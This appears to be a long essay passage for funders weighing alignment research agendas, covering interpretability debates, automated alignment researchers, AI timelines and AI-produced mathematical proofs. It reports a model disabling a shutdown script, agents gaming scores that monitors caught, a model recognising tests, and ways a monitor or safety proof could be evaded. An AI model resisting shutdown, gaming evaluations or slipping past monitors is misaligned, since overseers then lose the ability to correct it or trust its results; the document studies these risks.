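The team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clearer case of trying simple methods first. While solving a series of maths problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need to look inside the network. The same instruction did not always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models, so confusion may not explain every case.

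### The reply from ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows everything at once, and often reveals that the programmer made wrong assumptions. Understanding could matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model may be scheming.

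He also argued that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models. Somebody who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working. Many pragmatic methods will definitely fail eventually, he wrote, and their users are "just hoping that they'll last long enough".

Gao disputed the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit (the parts of a network thought to produce a behaviour) and see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team now trains new models in which most of the weights are zero, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*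 (2025) learned from Python code and had to choose between two ways of completing it, so they are far simpler than a chatbot.

Even a circuit that passes the removal test may be wrong. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to an output, another adds 3 and a third subtracts 3. Removing the last two leaves the output at 5, so the first part seems to explain the whole output. On a different input, where the third part is inactive, the real network gives 8 and the circuit still gives 5. A commenter under *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warned that removing many parts of a large network can produce almost any result in this way. Gao acknowledged that existing measures are imperfect and that every current method scores zero on the strictest ones. He hopes to start with a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and concedes that full understanding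 may be impossible.

Christopher Potts of Stanford is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study, because people built the networks and can inspect every part of them. This access helps, but a critic of Gao's post doubted that it would be enough, because answering a question about a model with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure that might change the answer, and a large model contains too much detail for that. If Gao would settle for a good but incomplete argument, the critic saw little difference between his goal and the pragmatic one.

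The researcher Richard Ngo objected that asking for results within ten years steers people away from discoveries like Newton's and Darwin's, because neither man could have said beforehand how his theories would change the world. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It would also welcome a complex theory that verifiably worked on a real task, which Timaeus tried to provide with its reward-model experiment.

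*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes a more practical criticism. If interpretability methods must always beat simpler ones on a metric, researchers will keep whatever improves the metric, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. In the 2025 SAE results, for example, the probe was the better detector, but the team noticed the problem with question marks through the SAEs. A probe might also have revealed it.

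### What automated researchers achieved

AI systems can also use fast feedback. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that invented and tested ways to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

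For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent described its method in a short paper, and an AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

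A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that it closed. If a model was honest 60% of the time and training raised this to 90%, the method closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

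Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten faults. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and nearly always helped in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke the fault.

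For comparison, 28 safety researchers, all of whom had published on at least one of the ten faults, each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of them. They submitted 30 ideas. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky scores. If 150 methods were equally good, with a true score of 50 and random errors of about 5 points, the highest would score about 63. In its summary, Anthropic reports that its agents closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for the average human proposal, but that the best automated method was only 20% better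 than the best human one.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher earned $150 an hour. Five agents could work for 48 hours for about $960, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours. These figures leave out the cost of chips for training and the other agents, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people should not spend much of their time on this kind of search.

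The methods may also have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but on their 200-prompt test of instruction following, only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points would have counted as clear damage. Scores on this test fell for all ten faults, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. If training had no effect and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, ten independent scores would all fall about one time in 1,000. These ten are not independent, because they share prompts and some models, but the pattern still looks more like a real decline than chance.

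In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected version scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the released model, with only about 2,400 training examples. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same automated audit that produced these scores, so they are weaker evidence about new situations than the hidden benchmark results were.

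The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the reported methods involved cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have succeeded.

They also limit their claims to faults that somebody can already measure. Earlier in 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that agents had outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, which is closer to the problem of controlling superhuman AI. But much alignment research has no reliable score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents' mistakes on such problems would be concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to notice. Because agents share weights and training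 data, many might make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

### The same three questions for empirical work

Empirical work has a short time horizon when a developer can use the result immediately. Anthropic used the steering vector in an audit of a model it was about to release, and the automated researchers needed days. The DeepMind team wants its research to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results in the next two to five. But much of its work is meant for models that do not exist yet, so it may take years to find out whether a two-week experiment was useful.

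The success criteria of empirical work are much easier to check than those of most theory, but a proxy task can be misleading. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceived people strategically.

The team also has a stopping rule for each project but none for the pragmatic approach as a whole. If its methods failed on a future model, the team could conclude that it had chosen the wrong proxies and pick new ones. Under a stricter rule, the team would choose a set of methods and a new model in advance, and specify how many of the methods had to keep working without changes.

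Empirical interpretability work that fails to achieve its main safety goal usually still yields a better product or tool. Even if linear probes never catch a scheming AI, a company can use them to monitor for misuse with little compute, and researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find errors in their data. But a chatbot that flatters people less won't necessarily be any safer if it becomes far more capable, so only part of the commercial value should count as a safety benefit.

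### Will the methods work on later models?

The DeepMind team expects that if powerful AI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will look fairly similar to current language models. This is a reasonable guess for the next few years, but models with similar designs can still behave differently. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that an established test can stop working when a model gets better at recognising it.

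Prefilling may be the next method to fail. Researchers make a model begin its answer with words such as "My secret is" and see how it continues, which is among the best current ways to extract hidden information. A commenter on the team's post expected more capable models to notice when this is done, and suggested training a current model to know about prefilling and then testing whether it still works. Experiments like this could show early that a method will fail, but only if researchers correctly guess what future models will be able to do.

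Chen and colleagues' tests on larger models are encouraging, but a model 4.7 times the size of a very small one is still far smaller than a frontier model. The agents also worked on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they optimised their methods directly on those models, so this did not test whether the methods transfer. Nobody has checked whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier models usually receive.

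Suppose a method has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of still working on each new generation of models. Its chance of lasting five generations is 0.8^5, or about 33%. That is acceptable if researchers notice each failure and can repair it within weeks. Anthropic noticed the problem with Sonnet 4.5 partly because a score of 0% was surprising. A model that hid its suspicions and misbehaved at a believable rate would have given less warning. Fast feedback therefore protects least against failures that a capable model hides, or that do irreversible damage the first time they occur. Christiano fears that existing methods could fail together in these same circumstances.

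### Would the laboratories pay for it anyway?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI paid for most of the work described here, and they have commercial reasons to continue, because customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, leak private information or obey instructions hidden in a web page. A donor who pays for another attempt to fix these faults may therefore change very little. If there were an 80% chance that a company would have done the same work at the same time, the empirical grant in the earlier hypothetical example would be worth about 0.8 units instead of 4.1.

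This discount applies to ambitious work as well as pragmatic research, because companies fund both. OpenAI paid for the sparse models behind Gao's argument. Anthropic's chief executive argued for the field in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* sets out the company's plan to build frontier systems that people can understand.

The DeepMind team says it chooses its research freely and did not change course to prove itself useful to Google. But an employer can close a team or keep its results private. Companies also have less reason to pay for work on rare failures that customers never see, or for independent checks of their own claims.

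Donors can probably add more by paying for a trainee or a new hidden benchmark than by paying a person $150 an hour to look for a slightly better score on an old benchmark. Automated researchers need someone to define the fault and build a test they cannot see, and Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark did not produce methods that generalised. Trainees at MATS, the programme where Timaeus's Jesse Hoogland had trained, produced several of the projects that the DeepMind team uses as examples.

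## Time horizons, success tests and fallback value compared

The table compares the six cases. Each programme's own statements are in plain text, and inferences from its plans and record are in italics. "None published" means the programme has not publicly named a stopping rule.

| Case | Horizon | Success criterion | Stopping rule | Fallback value | Main assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
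| MIRI | *Before smarter-than-human AI; no date* | Practical foundations for AI that people could align | None published | *Proofs, trained researchers and contacts* | *The builders of powerful AI would adopt the foundations* |
| ARC | Before broadly superhuman AI | Explain trained models automatically, including models of real-world data, and answer questions that sampling cannot | None for the agenda; ARC will drop any method that scales worse than training | *Theorems, estimators for simple networks, test problems* | Finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour |
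| Timaeus | Safety gains in frontier models 6–12 months after early 2025; more robust methods after two years or more | Concrete safety improvements in frontier models | None published | *Data attribution tools, trained researchers* | *Gradient descent behaves enough like a Bayesian learner* |
| ARIA | End of 2027 | Verified applications on important systems, and the toolkit behind them | None published; *ARIA can stop between phases* | Open-source tools for others to build on | AI agents can speed up verification without anyone trusting them blindly |
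| UK Alignment Project | 6–24 months per grant | Outcomes agreed for each project | Funders may end a grant that a team cannot finish; none for the whole fund | *New researchers, published results* | *Small, short grants can produce something useful in time* |
| Google DeepMind | Useful within about ten years, preferably two to five | Progress on a measurable proxy task | At most one extension for an exploratory project; none for the approach | *Tools for monitoring and improving current products* | The first dangerous systems will resemble current language models |

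No programme has publicly named a result that would make it give up its whole approach. The existing rules cover single grants, methods or projects, where giving up loses the least. A funder could extend them to a whole approach by agreeing, for example, to end its support if four of the first five projects fail. ARC would be the easiest case for such a rule, because it makes specific conjectures and thinks a failure could well show within a year. MIRI and ARIA both gave up large projects without a rule of this kind, but outsiders had to wait for the people who designed the work to decide that it was over.

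The horizons measure different things, so a funder can't rank the programmes by them. ARIA's is the date its funding ends, the Alignment Project's is the length of a grant, and ARC's is an event whose date nobody knows. Google DeepMind's team tries to judge a research direction within two weeks, but it also gives the longest period in the table. Timaeus is the only theory-first group that set dates for its results, and it is behind schedule.

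Only ARIA says much about what would remain if its larger hopes failed, and it treats the tools that would remain as a main goal. Some kinds of fallback value also help sooner than others. A company can use a monitor immediately, but a theorem or a newly trained researcher may take years to make any AI system safer. If powerful AI arrives early, theory could miss its main goal and lose much of its fallback value too.

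### How a deadline changes the value of slow research

A funder can add a deadline to an expected-value calculation like this:

value = *P* × *Q* × *B* + *F*

*P* is the chance that the work succeeds by a given date, *Q* is the chance that this date comes before powerful AI, *B* is the benefit of success and *F* is the fallback value. The numbers below are invented. Under the early forecast, powerful AI has a 22.5% chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. Under the late forecast, the chance is 2% a year.

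| Agenda and forecast | *P* | *Q* | *B* | *F* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year agenda, early forecast | 20% | 60% | 20 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Two-year agenda, late forecast | 20% | 96% | 20 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Ten-year agenda, early forecast | 10% | 8% | 100 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Ten-year agenda, late forecast | 10% | 82% | 100 | 1 | 9.2 |

The two-year agenda is one and a half times as valuable under the late forecast as under the early one, and the ten-year agenda is five times as valuable. If an early arrival also cut the ten-year agenda's fallback value to 0.2, its value under the early forecast would be 1.0.

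A funder who is unsure which forecast is right should average each agenda's benefit across the two, weighted by each forecast's probability. With these numbers, the agendas tie when the funder gives the late forecast an 18% chance, so someone who thinks powerful AI is probably close could still prefer the slow agenda. But if powerful AI is far away, other researchers will have time to do the same work. Halving the benefit of both agendas under the late forecast to allow for this raises the tie point to 29%.

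### What forecasters expect

Both invented forecasts resemble real ones. The early forecast has a median of just under three years, close to when Geoffrey Irving expects superintelligence. Its 22.5% chance for the first year is lower than the chance of about a third that Paul Christiano gives if developers do not slow down.

The late forecast is close to that of the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, about what a 2% chance each year would produce. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

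The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A safety theory could come too late even if no system met that standard, for instance if a system automated AI research but was only average at legal work. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A funder who uses 2050 as the deadline for alignment research is therefore probably allowing too much time.

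The forecasting group AI Futures tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued for two years, AI could complete tasks 40 to 64 times longer than it can now. This rate describes progress on measurable tasks, so it supports an early forecast for powerful AI only if the same progress extends to work that is harder to measure.

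### Could AI shorten theory's schedule?

The formula treats the research schedule as fixed, but the progress that brings powerful AI closer could also speed up the research. Suppose six years of the ten-year agenda go to proving things and four to choosing definitions and deciding which results would matter for safety. If AI makes the proving ten times faster, the agenda takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. Under the early forecast, the chance of finishing before powerful AI rises from 8% to 31%, and the agenda's value rises from 1.8 to 4.1. Speeding up the two-year agenda in the same proportion raises its value only from 2.9 to 3.7.

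Slow research therefore gains most from AI assistance, but the work that AI does not speed up limits the gain. Even if proofs were instant, the other four years of work would remain, and the agenda would be worth 4.6. If proving took four years and everything else took six, instant proofs would raise the agenda's value only to about 3.2.

ARC and ARIA are both acting on the hopeful version of this argument. *Returning to ARC* advertises for an "automation lead" to build tools, organise the group's use of AI, and get access to models and computing power.

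### What AI proved in 2026

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results including answers to two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company says its model generated the arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

OpenAI followed this on 6 October with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful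 ones and each family answers one problem, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per solved problem, which still costs very little compared with a mathematician's salary.

Most of the manuscripts' main results had no machine-checked proof, though sources differ on the share that did. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that 162 manuscripts, or 22%, had their main result checked in Lean. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, put the share at about 42%. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs, which may explain the increase. The two figures may also use different totals, since 162 would be 44% of the 372 families if each manuscript belonged to a different one.

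Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected others whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

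The Lean proofs are easier to check. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading every Lean proof in the release and confirming that they were internally consistent, without claiming to understand any of them.

A larger result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the AI model Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

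Nobody could have refereed this proof by reading it. The certificate relies on Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks the logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize.

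It is no longer reasonable to plan a theory-first agenda on the assumption that people will have to find all of its proofs. How much AI will help is much less certain. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, a funder can't tell whether safety conjectures are more like the problems the model solved or the ones it didn't. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until other people can use the model. Alpöge, by contrast, chose the approach for Claude and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps.

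### Proving a conjecture and finding the right one

The checkers could certify 17 million lines in a day because mathematicians had long agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis and had already written that statement into Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, has been much harder to assess. On 26 October the company announced a proof that the theory exists, meaning it has a sound mathematical basis. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* criticised the announcement for not explaining what "existence" meant. The post initially suggested that the result might cover only a small volume of space, but was corrected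 after a reader said it appeared to cover infinite space. A specialist in the subject could not tell from the announcement which theorem OpenAI was claiming.

Theory-first safety research has more problems like Yang–Mills, where the central object still needs a rigorous definition, than like the Riemann hypothesis, which is already stated precisely. ARC still has to define "mechanistic", Timaeus has to say what deception would look like in a network's geometry, and ARIA's original gatekeeper needed a definition of harm. An AI system cannot prove these conjectures until somebody turns them into precise statements.

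A precise statement can also be the wrong one to prove. Suppose researchers define harmful actions as the commands on a list, which includes deleting a log file. An AI system proves that a monitor blocks every harmful action, and Lean accepts the proof. An agent could still overwrite the log with blank lines, because that command isn't on the list. A better prover would not catch the mistake, since the proof contains no error. People must still check whether the statement describes the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) says of Lean and seL4's developers say of their own proofs.

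People can also misread what a correct proof establishes. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In mathematics, such a mismatch mostly causes confusion. If the same thing happened with a safety proof, developers could apply the paper's unchecked explanation of why one system is safe to a new system.

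Choosing the definition can be a large part of a discovery. A machine given MIRI's definition of a logical inductor might now quickly prove what follows from it, but somebody would still have had to think of judging a reasoner by whether traders could exploit its prices, and to ask whether the answer would make AI safer.

### Will people remain the bottleneck?

AI may take over some of this work too. Techno-Science's *After Claude’s breakthrough, will mathematicians change careers?* points out that computers already suggest conjectures, some of them original. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, generated some of the questions in the October release, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

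Judging whether a theorem is relevant to safety is harder to automate than inventing a conjecture. In pure mathematics, a definition can be judged by the further theorems it leads to, which a machine can help find and check. A definition in safety research also has to capture what could go wrong in a system that does not exist yet. No benchmark measures whether it does, and even the expert advisers who reviewed MIRI in 2016 disagreed about this. Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised to look good in the short term.

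Even if AI became good at this kind of judgement, people would still have reason to check it, because a misaligned system could choose a definition of harm that let it pursue its own goals. Ammann notes in her thesis for ARIA that as proof search grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit those most carefully. ARIA is paying for tools to find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If these tools work, AI could help people choose definitions faster while people still made the final decision, and the four years in the example above would also shrink.

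Some agendas also need people to understand the proofs. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something counts as a proof only if it gives people insight. This standard is too strict for ARIA's purposes, because an operator can rely on a verified program after checking the specification and the proof checker. ARC expects its explanations to be unreadable anyway. The argument is stronger for MIRI and Timaeus, which wanted a theory that researchers could use to think about new systems. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by McBurnett, wants his field to give less credit for finding proofs first and more for digesting them. Safety theorists would need to do the same if AI systems started producing hundreds of theorems for them.

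A proof can help other researchers before it has been fully checked. According to *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, had removed technical complications from his work. But nobody had finished checking the proof, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. Anything he builds on it will fail if it is wrong.

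### Fund theory now, or wait until it is cheaper?

The case for waiting is strongest for conjectures already stated precisely. A two-year grant to prove one may fund a result that a model could soon produce in a few days. A funder could check by trying the conjecture on a strong model before making the award, but this will not always be possible, because OpenAI has not released the model that produced the October results. ARIA made a similar decision on a larger scale when it cancelled its machine-learning award.

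The case for starting now is strongest for work that turns a vague worry into a problem an AI system can work on. This fits Christiano's argument for preparing a backup before current safety methods fail. He adds that in the rush after a failure, people would struggle to take on ambitious projects that nobody had already systematised, and that AI systems could do only a limited amount of research in parallel in a short time. Definitions and test problems prepared beforehand would still be useful then. ARC's collection of tiny trained networks and its estimation contest are examples, because both give an AI system a specific task and a way to score the answer.

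Waiting two years cuts the chance of finishing in time by 40% under the early forecast, but by only 4% under the late one. Under the early forecast, each pound spent after the delay would have to achieve about 1.7 times as much to make up for it. Slow research is therefore more valuable but less urgent under the late forecast.

A funder can delay only part of a project. Suppose a project needs £400,000 of work on definitions and £600,000 of work on proofs, and that proofs will be ten times cheaper in two years. Starting the whole project now costs £1 million, and delaying all of it for two years cuts this to £460,000. Paying for the definitions now and the proofs in two years also costs £460,000, but the project finishes sooner.

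Researchers can't fully separate the stages, because they often learn that a definition is bad by trying to prove something with it. The early stage therefore needs some proof work too. AI could make this trial and error much faster and reveal failures sooner. OpenAI's claims on 26 October included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-trusted conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain problems. If an AI system refuted a safety agenda's central conjecture, the funder would have the clear evidence of failure that most of the programmes in the table lack.

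The danger in starting early is defining the wrong problem, as MIRI's experience suggests. A machine could now prove hundreds of irrelevant theorems for very little money, which might look like progress. Before paying for proofs in bulk, a funder could ask for a conjecture in a form that a proof checker accepts, an explanation of what developers would do differently if it were true, and a small trained network to test it on.
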